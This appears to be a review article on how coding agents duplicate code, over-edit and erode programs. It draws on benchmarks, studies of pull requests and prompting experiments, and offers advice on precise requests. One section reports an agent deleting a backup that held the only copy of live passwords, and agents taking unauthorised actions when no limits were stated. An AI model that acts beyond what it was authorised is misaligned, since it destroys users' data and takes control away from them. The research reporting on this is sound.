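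At the third checkpoint, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote `parse_literal`, a 65-line function that reads numbers in several formats. The next checkpoint introduced a third signal value, X, for an unknown state. Opus copied the function, named the copy `parse_3val_literal` and changed it to accept X. Both versions use the same search pattern and mostly the same error messages. Orlanski estimates that adding an option such as `allow_x=True` to the original would have saved more than 60 lines. The agent also duplicated the 150-line class that evaluates circuits. The program grew from 627 lines to 5,204 over the eight checkpoints, and the agent never merged either pair.

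The copied parser is a Type 3 clone. Huang and colleagues expect agents to produce mainly Type 4 clones, which are written from scratch, but agents evidently also copy text when they extend a program. SlopCodeBench detects structural duplicates, so it would miss many Type 4 clones, and its duplication figures are probably too low.

Copying a function can look like the smaller change to someone who measures only edits to existing code. Adding the option would mean editing `parse_literal` and its callers, while pasting a copy leaves the existing function unchanged. An instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible could therefore encourage duplication when a task adds functionality. Zhu and colleagues found that such an instruction helps with one-line bugs, but they tested it on isolated functions, where copying was not an alternative.

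In other cases the agent edits the existing function and keeps adding to it. In the code-search problem, GPT-5.2-Codex built the same kind of search result in four places inside one function of more than 140 lines. In a resource-management program, Opus 4.7 replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with its own code, which handles each of seven options with a nearly identical pair of branches. The main function grew from 38 lines to 240.

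### Comparison with human projects

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects. The agents' programs averaged 0.44 for verbosity and 0.68 for erosion, compared with 0.19 and 0.34 for the human projects. Project size and popularity made little difference. Projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars had about the same verbosity as those with more than 10,000.

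This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The researchers chose many of the patterns that count as wasteful code because agents often produce them. The human projects also had years of maintenance, while the agents wrote new programs in a few sessions with no instruction to keep the code tidy.

Human projects and agents' runs differ less in how often the code gets worse than in how verbose and eroded it is. Verbosity rose over time in 68% of the human projects and 75.5% of the agents' runs, while erosion rose in 53% of the projects and 77% of the runs. The agents' programs also got worse several times faster per step, but a step for an agent is a whole new specification, while a step for a human project is the interval between two randomly chosen commits.

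People sometimes duplicate code deliberately. The maintainers of the `transformers` library, which implements many language models, keep a separate copy of similar code for each model. As a result, the library's verbosity is 0.451, slightly above the agents' average.

### Less copying in newer models

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard for the same 36 problems, includes newer models and lists duplicated lines separately. Effort is the setting for how much a model reasons. The second numerical column shows the share of checkpoints at which the program passed all current and earlier tests.

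| Model | Effort | Duplicated lines | Checkpoints passed | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 1.9% | 16.3% | 0.559 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 2.2% | 12.8% | 0.495 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 8.5% | 14.3% | 0.700 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 3.3% | 13.3% | 0.467 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 20.3% | 13.3% | 0.754 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Medium | 2.5% | 15.3% | 0.789 |
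| GPT-5.5 | High | 4.4% | 14.8% | 0.494 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | High | 11.2% | 9.7% | 0.745 |
| Kimi K2.6 | High | 14.4% | 10.7% | 0.765 |

Most of the newer models duplicate less code than the models from early 2026, which typically had duplication rates of 7% to 14%. The exception is GPT-6 Sol, which duplicated eight times as much at extra-high effort as at medium. Opus 5.5 duplicated less at higher effort, so more reasoning doesn't consistently reduce duplication. Erosion hasn't improved as clearly, and several newer models still put most of their program's complexity in a few large functions.

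These figures cover only structural duplicates within a program that the agent wrote itself. They don't show whether newer models are better at finding a helper function in someone else's repository, or how much duplication reaches merged pull requests.

### Prompts against untidy code

Orlanski and colleagues also tested whether instructions could prevent the decline. The ordinary prompt only told the agent to implement the specification. The anti-slop prompt also listed things to avoid, including unusual defensive checks, trivial wrappers, deep nesting and very large functions. The plan-first prompt required the agent to plan, write a simple solution and then refactor it.

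| Model | Prompt | Checkpoints passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Ordinary | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Ordinary | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
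| GPT-5.5 | Ordinary | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

The anti-slop and plan-first prompts both made the code tidier from the start, and the anti-slop prompt had the larger effect. But in most cases the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next, at about the same rate as with the ordinary prompt. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better code than it started with. The tidier programs also tended to pass fewer checkpoints. GPT-5.5 had the largest drops. It passed 29 of the 196 checkpoints with the ordinary prompt, 18 with the anti-slop prompt and 16 with the plan-first prompt.

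The anti-slop prompt also reduced duplicated lines, from 8.4% to 6.5% for GPT-5.3 Codex and from 7.4% to 4.7% for GPT-5.4. These figures come from the leaderboard, where cost and erosion identify the matching runs. Neither prompt tells the agent to look for existing functions or merge duplicates, so the experiment doesn't show what a direct instruction to reuse code would achieve. After the first checkpoint, the anti-slop prompt tells the agent to focus only on adding the new features, which may discourage the refactoring that would remove a copy.

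### Feedback after each change

More recent results show that the decline isn't inevitable. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) gave agents feedback while they worked on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems. Whenever an agent changed code, a program sent it a list of the functions it had touched that had a cyclomatic complexity above 6, along with general advice on simplifying them. A control group received only the advice, equally often, and another group received no messages.

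The advice alone lowered erosion by 0.13 to 0.38, depending on the model. With the complexity reports added, erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint for all four models, which were smaller ones such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Chapados and colleagues detected no change in correctness for any single model, though they can't rule out a small loss on this benchmark. They repeated their advice, which may be why it worked better than the instructions from Orlanski and colleagues, who gave theirs once per checkpoint.

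Much of the improvement came from splitting large functions into smaller ones. When Chapados and colleagues merged every eligible helper called only once back into its caller, only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion remained for three of the models. Splitting can still make code easier to read and test, and the total number of branches also fell by 14% to 21% for those models. But a low erosion score doesn't guarantee that code is easy to extend. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) finds that complexity and verbosity don't fully explain the differences in how well an agent can build on earlier code by agents and by humans.

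The complexity reports also don't identify duplicates. An agent could split `parse_literal` and `parse_3val_literal` into short functions, meet the limit and still leave two parsers. Verbosity, which includes duplicated lines, fell for three of the four models, but Chapados and colleagues don't report how much of the drop was due to less duplication.

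## Duplicate functions in real pull requests

RepoReuse and SlopCodeBench measure duplication in tasks that researchers designed. Two 2026 studies of duplication in pull requests that agents submitted to public projects seem to reach conflicting conclusions. Huang and colleagues found that agents duplicate existing code more than people do, while Uchoa and colleagues judged that agents' duplicated code largely resembles people's.

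Both studies use the dataset from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents: Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Collection ended on 1 August 2025, so the agents are more than a year old.

### Comparing new functions with existing ones

Huang and colleagues looked for duplicate functions in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source framework for building AI agents. crewAI has more pull requests in the dataset than any other repository, and they come from both agents and people. For each pull request, the researchers listed the existing functions and the functions that the change added, leaving out any that the author had only moved or renamed.

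A model trained on code then turned every function into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for functions that do similar things. This makes it possible to look for Type 4 clones, which do the same job in different code. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The Max Redundancy Score of a pull request is the highest similarity between any new function f and any existing function g:

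Max Redundancy Score = max over f and g of cos(v(f), v(g))

Here v(f) is the embedding of f. Suppose a pull request to the online shop adds two functions, with these invented similarities:

| New function | `normalize_phone` | `save_user` | `load_rows` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `clean_phone_number` | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| `print_receipt` | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The pull request scores 0.84. `print_receipt` is original, but it doesn't lower the score, because Huang and colleagues reason that one badly duplicated function is enough to cause trouble later.

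The score averaged 0.2867 for agents' pull requests, 1.87 times the 0.1532 average for people's. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### What the higher score could mean

The score has no cut-off above which two functions count as duplicates, so these averages aren't shares of duplicated code. Huang and colleagues also don't report reading the closest pairs to check whether they do the same job. They found the difference mainly at scores between 0.3 and 0.8, though the clearest duplicates should be near the top of the scale.

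Because the score is a maximum, it also tends to rise with the number of new functions. If each new function has a 10% chance of closely resembling an existing one, a pull request with one new function has a 10% chance of containing a close match, and a pull request with ten has a 65% chance. Agents could therefore score higher by adding more functions, even if each function is as original as a person's. Comparing pull requests with equal numbers of new functions would have avoided this problem.

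Huang and colleagues also don't explain how they score a pull request that adds no function. If it counts as zero, the averages depend heavily on how often each group adds functions. For example, if every pull request with a new function scored 0.6, whoever wrote it, the published averages would mean that 48% of the agents' pull requests and 26% of the people's added a function. A score of zero for the rest is plausible because people's average is low, yet most new functions resemble at least something in a large repository.

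Tests could also raise the agents' scores. They tend to look alike, because each one prepares an input, calls the code and checks the result, and Huang and colleagues don't mention excluding tests. Agents often write more of them than people do. Microsoft reports that in dotnet/runtime, the core repository of its .NET programming platform, tests made up 65.7% of the lines added by merged Copilot pull requests, compared with 49.9% in a sample of human ones.

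The higher score is therefore weak evidence at best. It comes from a single Python repository and may partly reflect how many functions agents add. It does fit the benchmark result from Ma and colleagues, in which agents failed to call between a quarter and a half of the library functions they were meant to build on.

### Similar additions and smaller deletions

The amount of added code hardly differed between the two groups. Huang and colleagues compared them by counting lines in each changed file across 3,858 pull requests from Python repositories with more than 500 stars.

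| Average lines per changed file | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Code added | 23.01 | 23.78 |
| Code removed | 25.51 | 16.60 |
| Multi-line strings added | 15.79 | 16.48 |
| Multi-line strings removed | 26.26 | 8.47 |

On average, people's changes shortened the code in a file by 2.5 lines, while agents' changes lengthened it by 7.2. Of the two differences in removals, only the one for multi-line strings, which often hold documentation in Python, was statistically significant, so a few large deletions could account for the other.

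The agents' smaller removals are consistent with the function copying in SlopCodeBench, but they could also mean that people do more of the cleanup. A reviewer who looks only at the number of added lines would see no difference between the agents' pull requests and the people's. Cyclomatic complexity wouldn't distinguish them either, since only five of the agents' files and six of the people's reached the high-risk range.

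### Clones with similar text

Uchoa and colleagues ran NiCad, which finds clones by comparing the text of functions, on 7,851 merged agent pull requests in four languages. They ran it before and after every commit (a saved step in the history of a change). NiCad reported a clone if two fragments had at least six lines and were at least 70% similar. The researchers attributed a clone to the agent if it first appeared after the agent's commit, or if the commit added another copy to an existing group of clones.

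NiCad found clones in 497 of the pull requests, or 6.3%. These contained 2,910 distinct cloned fragments, about six per pull request. The researchers also give a total of 28,425 clones, but that figure counts a fragment again in each commit where it appears.

Three researchers checked a sample of 227 fragments by hand and confirmed 214 as clones. They sorted these by type:

| Language | Pull requests examined | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
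|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5,381 | 11 | 13 | 19 |
| C# | 1,136 | 8 | 6 | 11 |
| Java | 1,003 | 27 | 16 | 31 |
| Ruby | 331 | 16 | 18 | 38 |
| All | 7,851 | 62 (29.0%) | 53 (24.8%) | 99 (46.3%) |

More than a quarter of the confirmed clones were identical apart from layout and comments, so agents do copy text. The overall shares mostly reflect Java and Ruby, which accounted for 68% of the confirmed clones but only 17% of the pull requests.

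Type 2 clones, which differ only in names or literal values, were more common than earlier studies had reported in code written by people. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* warns reviewers about a similar pattern, in which new helper functions duplicate existing ones under slightly different names.

Some clones in the count are not missed chances to reuse an existing function. Two new functions in the same pull request can be clones of each other, and Uchoa and colleagues point out that a Java framework may require nearly identical code in several places.

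### Most clones last until the merge

Uchoa and colleagues then traced when clones appeared and disappeared within each pull request. One pull request can contain several clones with different histories, so it may count in more than one row.

| Commits in which the clone appears | Pull requests | Still there at the merge |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 51 | No |
| One in the middle | 54 | No |
| Last only | 121 | Yes |
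| Beginning to middle | 32 | No |
| Several in the middle | 46 | No |
| Middle to end | 121 | Yes |
| All | 287 | Yes |

In 529 of the 712 cases, or 74%, the clone became part of the project. The share was 84% for clones that appeared in several commits and 54% for those in only one. Uchoa and colleagues conclude that a clone tends to stay unless someone deals with it soon after it appears. The comparison is partly circular, though, because if someone removes a clone at once, it appears in only one commit.

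The data show when a clone disappeared, but not who noticed it. The researchers didn't analyse the review comments, so reviewers may have seen and accepted some of the clones that lasted. They also left out unmerged pull requests, including any that reviewers rejected because of duplication.

### Why the two conclusions differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the two methods detect different types of clone. NiCad finds Types 1 to 3, while Huang and colleagues designed their score to find Type 4. NiCad would never report `clean_phone_number` because it is too short and shares too little text with `normalize_phone`. The embedding method would at least compare the two functions.

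But the Max Redundancy Score also rises with copied text, since an exact copy scores 1. Huang and colleagues describe the agents' excess as Type 4 clones, but they didn't sort the matches by type, so their data can't confirm this.

Uchoa and colleagues also had no human control group. They compared their results with earlier studies of human code, including one of their own, and found a similar mix of clone types and similar persistence through review. This comparison doesn't show how often agents create clones compared with people, because the mix of types could be the same whether agents created them twice as often or half as often.

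Both findings could therefore be true, because agents may copy text much as people do and also write more functions that do an existing function's job with different code. Testing this would require running both methods on agents' and people's pull requests that come from the same repositories and add the same number of new functions.

Both studies also compare new code only with code in the same repository, so they would miss a function that duplicates an outside library. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) found that agents added a library import in 29.5% of 26,760 pull requests, but added a new dependency in only 1.3%. The paper suggests that agents may avoid new libraries because they have trouble installing them. It's unclear how often the agents wrote their own version instead, and the study doesn't compare agents with human developers.

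### Reviewers' reactions

Huang and colleagues suspect that reviewers relax when agents' code looks plausible. They ran a model that recognises emotions in English text on the comments in their larger Python sample, excluding comments by bots. Most comments on both agents' and people's pull requests were neutral. Agents' pull requests drew more neutral, joyful and sad comments than people's did, and fewer comments expressing anger, disgust, fear or surprise.

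Overall, reviewers were no more negative about agents' work, but this doesn't show that they overlooked duplicates. The researchers measured tone across many repositories but redundancy only in crewAI, and they didn't check whether reviewers responded differently to pull requests with high redundancy scores. A reviewer can also ask politely for a duplicate to be removed, and may see little point in getting angry at a machine.

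Microsoft's experience in dotnet/runtime also suggests that reviewers don't relax when an agent wrote the code. From May 2025 to March 2026, merged Copilot pull requests received a median of 10 comments, compared with 7 for human ones. People added their own commits to 52% of the merged Copilot pull requests, while someone other than the author added commits to 10% of the human ones. Some of the extra comments may be instructions to the agent, and Microsoft stresses that Copilot and people worked on different kinds of tasks. The project is also unusually demanding, so its reviewers may be more careful than most.

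### "Use rootedParentOf util function"

In the public project cybersemics/em, a reviewer did notice that an agent should have used an existing function (Farrag, 2026, *Reviewing Beyond the Change*). The agent's pull request changed `src/actions/swapParent.ts`, and the reviewer's whole comment on it was "Use rootedParentOf util function."

That function was in another folder, in `src/selectors/rootedParentOf.ts`. The file existed before the agent started work, and the agent didn't change it. Farrag's method ignores names that appear in the part of the diff the reviewer is commenting on, so the function's name can't have appeared there. The reviewer must have known about the function or looked for it elsewhere.

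Judging by the names, the agent's code needed to find an item's parent, and the project already had a function for that. The agent may have written the logic itself or called a less suitable function. Either way, the fix is to call the existing function, but Farrag doesn't report whether the agent did. An emotion classifier would probably label the comment neutral although it points out a problem, which shows why tone is a poor guide to what reviewers notice.

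Farrag found the comment by automatically searching 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests for names of existing code outside the change. The search flagged 6.5% of them. About a fifth of these are false alarms, but the true share is probably higher than 6.5%, because a check of a sample suggested that the search finds only about 59% of such references on agents' pull requests.

Many of these comments don't concern duplicates. In the project Arize-ai/phoenix, for instance, an agent changed some documentation, and the reviewer suggested featuring the existing function `async_evaluate_dataframe` more prominently because it was the more common choice. Language models, with some human checks, classified 68% of the confirmed references on agents' pull requests as directing the author to the existing code, but that category includes requests to read or update the code as well as to reuse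 it.

Reviewers pointed to outside code more often in larger repositories. For each tenfold increase in the number of code files, the odds that a comment on an agent's pull request pointed to outside code rose by 35%. The increase was similar for people's pull requests, and the small difference in Farrag's main comparison disappeared when he accounted for which agent wrote the code and when. If agents were much worse than people at finding distant code, and reviewers noticed, the increase should have been steeper for agents.

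## What a vague request does to the size of the change

In December 2025, a programmer who posts as Gricha described an experiment in which they told a coding agent to "Implement improvements to codebase quality" and not to ask questions. Such a task has no end point, because the agent can always add another test, check or layer and count it as an improvement. A commenter on Hacker News (2025), a forum for programmers, objected that nobody agrees on what a high-quality codebase is, and that 200 people given the same exercise would produce 200 different results.

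An experiment like this can't show what a more precise request would have changed. It is still useful as an extreme case, because the request leaves out the desired behaviour, the limits of the change and the existing code to use, all of which everyday requests often leave out to a lesser degree. Researchers have studied each omission, but mostly by counting solved tasks, unrequested actions or function calls, so the effect on patch size must partly be inferred.

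### What programmers actually write

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) analysed 718 requests that programmers had used to open real sessions with coding agents. GPT-5.4 sorted the content of each request into categories based on GitHub's issue templates. The categories for a bug are the observed failure, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce it, the environment (such as software versions) and anything else. Those for a new feature are the feature itself, the motivation for it and anything else.

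In 88% of the requests, the programmer described only the bug or the feature, sometimes with an extra detail such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro gave so little information. The desired behaviour of a bug fix or the motivation for a feature appeared in 5% of the programmers' requests.

These requests averaged 1,427 characters, so a programmer can evidently write a long request without saying what the program should do.

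Patch sizes measured on SWE-bench may understate how much code agents add when they work from an ordinary request, because the benchmark's descriptions are unusually complete. This is a guess, since Kim and colleagues didn't measure patch size.

### The desired behaviour

Kim and colleagues took 381 SWE-bench tasks whose descriptions contained every category of information and removed the categories one by one to find out which omissions hurt. They ran four models (two versions each of DeepSeek V4 and MiMo V2.5) three times on every version of each task, always in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness. The table shows the average results for the 192 bug fixes.

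| Information in the request | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| All categories | 56.2% |
| Without additional information | 54.5% |
| Also without the environment | 55.2% |
| Also without the steps to reproduce | 54.4% |
| Also without the desired behaviour | 46.4% |

Removing the description of the desired behaviour lowered scores by 8.0 percentage points, more than four times as much as removing the other three categories together. Each of the four models lost between 7.1 and 8.9 points. For new features, removing the motivation lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, but the drop was statistically significant for only one model. The researchers suggest that a feature request already describes the desired behaviour, so there is less left to omit.

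All the versions in the table use the casual style of real requests. This style did no harm on average, as the models fixed as many bugs with the full casual version as with the original issue. Extra details did not make up for leaving out the desired behaviour. Requests with the problem and the desired behaviour scored 3.8 to 6.1 points higher than those with the problem and miscellaneous details.

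An agent told that "Signup rejects phone numbers with spaces" has to guess whether signup should remove the spaces, store the number as the customer typed it, or keep rejecting it with a clearer message. Storing the spaces would let the customer sign up, but billing removes spaces before it looks up a customer, so it would not find that customer.

Some of the 8 points may come from reasonable guesses that the benchmark's tests rejected, because they accept only behaviour compatible with the developer's choice. But a user who wanted that behaviour would also be dissatisfied with a different one. The agents didn't investigate much more to compensate. In a separate comparison, six of seven models took more steps when given realistic requests, by 1.8% on average.

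A wrong guess can make a patch larger as well as incorrect. An agent that is unsure which phone numbers to accept might add separate checks for spaces, hyphens, brackets and country codes. Zhu and colleagues found similar defensive code in the largest rewrites, although those models had a full specification. This experiment didn't include the leading models, which may guess better than the four it tested.

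### When leaving something out helps

More detail doesn't always improve the result. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) gave ten models standalone programming problems with altered descriptions. They removed a requirement, replaced precise words with vaguer ones, or added typing and formatting errors.

The effect depended on the benchmark. HumanEval describes each problem in a comment of 231 characters on average. There, the altered descriptions corrected about four wrong solutions for every ten right ones they broke. LiveCodeBench has longer descriptions with constraints, examples and input formats, which often repeat the same information. There, gains and losses were almost equal.

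One LiveCodeBench problem asks for the shortest trip that visits every city in a road network. The network has no loops, so a traveller who returns to the start must use every road twice. A traveller who can stop anywhere saves the longest path between two cities:

shortest trip = 2 × length of all roads − length of the longest path

In the sample network, the roads have a total length of 9 and the longest path is 7, so the answer is 2 × 9 − 7 = 11. The model subtracted the longest single road, 4, and got 14. When the researchers deleted the line that limits each road's length to one billion, the model used the correct formula. They believe the limit, together with a warning about overflow (numbers too large for the computer to store), had led the model to the wrong method.

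That explanation is plausible but hard to verify for a single case. We would also expect equal gains and losses if any rewording randomly changed which borderline problems a model solves. But Akli and colleagues identified 69 LiveCodeBench problems on which altered descriptions consistently helped several models.

The finding is consistent with RealSWE. Agents there also performed almost as well when a request omitted the environment or the steps to reproduce a bug, perhaps because they could work these out from the repository. The desired behaviour is harder to work out, because the existing code shows only what the program does now. A request can therefore be precise without including every detail. The standalone problems contain no existing code, so they can't be used to test whether a shorter description leads to a larger or smaller change.

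### The limits of the change

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do when nobody states the limits of a task. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and `.env.old`, a backup with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five files.

The researchers ran 76 scenarios with and without a paragraph stating what the user had authorised. The rest of the request and the folder stayed the same. The table shows how often Claude Code did at least one thing outside those limits.

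| Model | Limits stated | Limits removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The researchers wanted to measure whether agents infer limits, so giving agents a list of them was a problem for the test. The result is still good news for users, because a few sentences about the limits prevented most of the unrequested actions.

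The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 in the full benchmark of 500 scenarios, where the researchers also varied the style of the request, the complexity of the folder and other factors. Results from the smaller set were also unstable. MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 21.1% of the scenarios without stated limits with one random seed and in 6.6% with another.

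This experiment measures actions such as deleting files, reading passwords and rewriting configuration, not the amount of code. Qu and colleagues' definition of an overeager action does cover unrequested refactoring, because refactoring changes files without authorisation. But their automatic checks look only for specific violations in each scenario, so an agent could pass all of them and still add an unrequested `SignupForm` class.

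The harness can matter more than the wording of the prompt. On the full benchmark, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing. The tests ran without Claude Code's permission gate, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use. Still, an agent that stops to ask gives the user a second chance to state a limit, and Gricha's instruction not to ask questions removed that chance.

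Users easily forget to say how many tests they want. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, 81.5% of the agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified edited a test file. Many projects would want those tests, but others would want only one. A user can state the preference in one sentence. Otherwise, the agent has to infer it from the project's usual practice.

### The existing code to use

A request can define the behaviour and limits exactly and still lead to duplication, as the detailed requests in RepoReuse did. When the agent there was given a list of its own earlier functions and encouraged to reuse them, it reused more of those functions but not more of the library's. This suggests that naming a function makes an agent more likely to reuse that function, but not necessarily others.

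A Hacker News commenter needed new pages to follow an existing design standard but couldn't stop Claude from making its own button styles.

*Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* contains a real example of a better request. The program could already read data from GitHub, and the author wanted it to read from GitLab, a similar service, too. The author told the agent to base its work on three kinds of GitHub file (API, feed reader and response parser) and to write only their GitLab equivalents. The request ended with "Do not make changes to the UI".

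This request states the limits and points to existing code, but it uses that code as a model. An agent could follow it perfectly by copying each GitHub file and changing the details. That may be the right design if the two services will probably develop separately. If they should share code, the user has to name the functions the new files should call, or ask the agent to move the common parts into one place.

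Users also can't name a function unless they know it exists. Someone new to the shop's code wouldn't know to mention `normalize_phone`, but they can ask the agent to search for such a function before writing one. This may not be enough, since agents in RepoReuse often read a suitable function and then wrote the logic again.

### "Change only what is necessary"

Two studies seem to disagree about whether asking a model for a small change produces one. Zhu and colleagues asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, and unnecessary editing fell in all 50 settings. Luo and colleagues compared repair systems and found that an explicit instruction to make minimal changes made little difference. Systems with the instruction exceeded the developers' total changes by 209% on average, and systems without it by 191%.

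The first result is hard to attribute to anything but the wording, because the two requests differed by only one clause. The effect also appeared in five more tests with open models, where the average excess fell from 0.176 to 0.121 and the pass rate rose from 78.8% to 82.8%. When the researchers collected eight answers per task from three models, excess fell for all three, so the effect wasn't due to chance variation in single answers.

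Luo and colleagues' comparison can hide a real effect if designers add the instruction because their system writes long patches. Suppose a group of systems would exceed the developers' changes by 313% without the instruction, and the instruction removes a third of that excess, roughly the reduction Zhu and colleagues found. The group would then exceed the developers' changes by 209%, the figure Luo and colleagues report. The instruction would look useless compared with other systems' 191%, even though it had worked well.

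The ranking also depends on the measure of size. Total changes add inserted and deleted lines, while net changes subtract deleted lines from inserted ones. Systems with an explicit instruction did better on net changes, exceeding the developers by 168%, compared with 194% for systems without one. Neither comparison can isolate the effect of the instruction, but together they offer little support for the claim that it has none.

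The two studies also count different text. Zhu and colleagues measured edits to one function, whereas Luo and colleagues included tests and leftover scripts. An agent might apply "minimal" only to the fix and still write a long test file. Most of the extra edits that Goel and colleagues counted on SWE-bench Verified were tests, so an instruction that shortened only the fix would reduce the total only slightly.

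An instruction may also work less well over a long run. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the model wrote its only answer immediately after reading the instruction, but an agent may read it once and then make dozens of edits in response to errors and test results. Luo and colleagues found larger patches among systems that revise their work repeatedly. Whether the instruction becomes less effective during a run is an open question, though repeated advice kept agents' code simpler in Chapados and colleagues' experiment.

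Finally, it is much easier to tell which edits are necessary in a ten-line function with one planted bug than in a repository. In the short function, encouraging smaller edits also encourages the right answer, but in a repository the smallest plausible fix may miss a second place that needs the same change.

Luo and colleagues prompted a model to shorten finished patches written by another system, which removed most of the excess but broke many working repairs. Asking a model to keep a change small from the start may not break as many, because that is a different task from rewriting an existing patch.

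Asking for a small change probably reduces over-editing, but nobody has yet measured well by how much for agents in repositories. A direct test would give the same agent the same tasks with and without the instruction, and count code separately from tests. Goel and colleagues drafted prompts for an intervention on their agents, but they list them in their appendix as not run. In SlopCodeBench, the closest existing evidence, a prompt against untidy code made agents' programs less verbose but lowered GPT-5.5's pass rate.

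For a local bug, the instruction has almost no downside and is worth including, but it still leaves the agent to decide what is necessary. A specific limit, such as one function or one file, leaves the agent less to decide and lets a reviewer check whether the agent complied. For a new feature, an instruction to preserve existing code is riskier because it could encourage the agent to copy code.

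### The phone number request, written twice

The vague version of the request was:

> Signup rejects phone numbers with spaces. Please fix.

A precise version could be:

> Signup rejects phone numbers typed with spaces, such as 020 7946 0958. It should accept them and save the number without spaces. Use `normalize_phone` from `billing` and don't write a new helper. Change only the `signup` function and its imports, and keep the digit check as it is. Add one test that calls `signup` with this number.

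Each addition addresses a specific part of the agent's 36-line patch or prevents another wrong result.

| Addition | What it supplies | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Save the number without spaces | Desired behaviour | Storing the spaces, or only improving the error message |
| Use `normalize_phone` | Existing code to use | `clean_phone_number` |
| Change only `signup` and its imports | Limits of the change | `PhoneValidator` and `SignupForm` |
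| Keep the digit check as it is | Limits of the change | Moving the check and adding length limits |
| Add one test that calls `signup` | Limits of the change | Four tests that never call `signup` |

An agent that follows the precise version would produce the three-line fix and one useful test. The agent might not follow every part of the request, but the user can compare the patch with it line by line, which the vague version is not detailed enough to allow.

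Writing the precise version also reveals a decision that is easy to miss in the vague one. `normalize_phone` removes hyphens as well as spaces, so signup would start to accept 020-7946-0958 too. That is probably welcome, but a user who wants to allow spaces but not hyphens would need to say so.

A user who doesn't know about `normalize_phone` could replace that sentence with this one:

> Before writing a helper, search the repository for a function that already cleans phone numbers. Use it if it fits, and name it in your reply. If you find one but don't use it, explain why.

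## Why agents write new code instead of reusing old code

At least five reasons could explain why an agent writes `clean_phone_number` when `normalize_phone` already exists. Several can apply to the same patch, but each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never finds the function | An agent that has read the function calls it | Tested by experiment; accounts for only some of the missed reuse |
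| The agent finds the function but judges a fresh version safer or easier | Agents read a suitable function and then write their own | Experiments confirm the behaviour, but the motive is conjecture |
| Training rewards passing tests and puts no price on extra code | A penalty for extra code makes patches smaller | Tested for edits to single functions; conjecture for duplicates |
| The model assumes that the user wants a robust, complete solution | Stated limits make patches smaller | Experiments confirm that limits work, but the assumption is conjecture |
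| Repeated revision adds code and seldom removes it | Unneeded code comes from early attempts | Tested by experiment; a minor cause in newer agents |

### The agent never finds the function

Poor search is only part of the reason agents fail to reuse code. In Ma and colleagues' study, agents often didn't call suitable functions they had already read. Poor search explains more of the missed reuse in library code, where agents often never opened the function.

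Even with access to the whole repository, an agent may write new code instead of reusing what exists. An engineer writing for CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine bugs from the project's millions of lines of code. One version of the agent could query a search index, one could read the files directly, and one could do both. One bug was in how Kubernetes sorts containers. The developers fixed it using an existing field, `RestartCount`, but all three versions of the agent added a new field, `Attempt`. This is a single case with one model and a five-minute limit, and the engineer doesn't report whether the agents had seen `RestartCount`.

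A vague prompt makes existing code harder to find because it gives the agent no name to search for. For example, "Signup rejects phone numbers with spaces" leads the agent to the signup code, where it can fix the fault directly. If the billing code already has a function that removes the spaces, nothing in the prompt would lead the agent to it.

Naming a file can also narrow an agent's search too much. In early trials of the Kubernetes experiment, agents with both tools skipped the index when the bug report named specific files, so the engineer made them use the index. A request that names only the file to change might likewise discourage an agent from looking for helpers elsewhere.

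### The agent finds the function but writes its own

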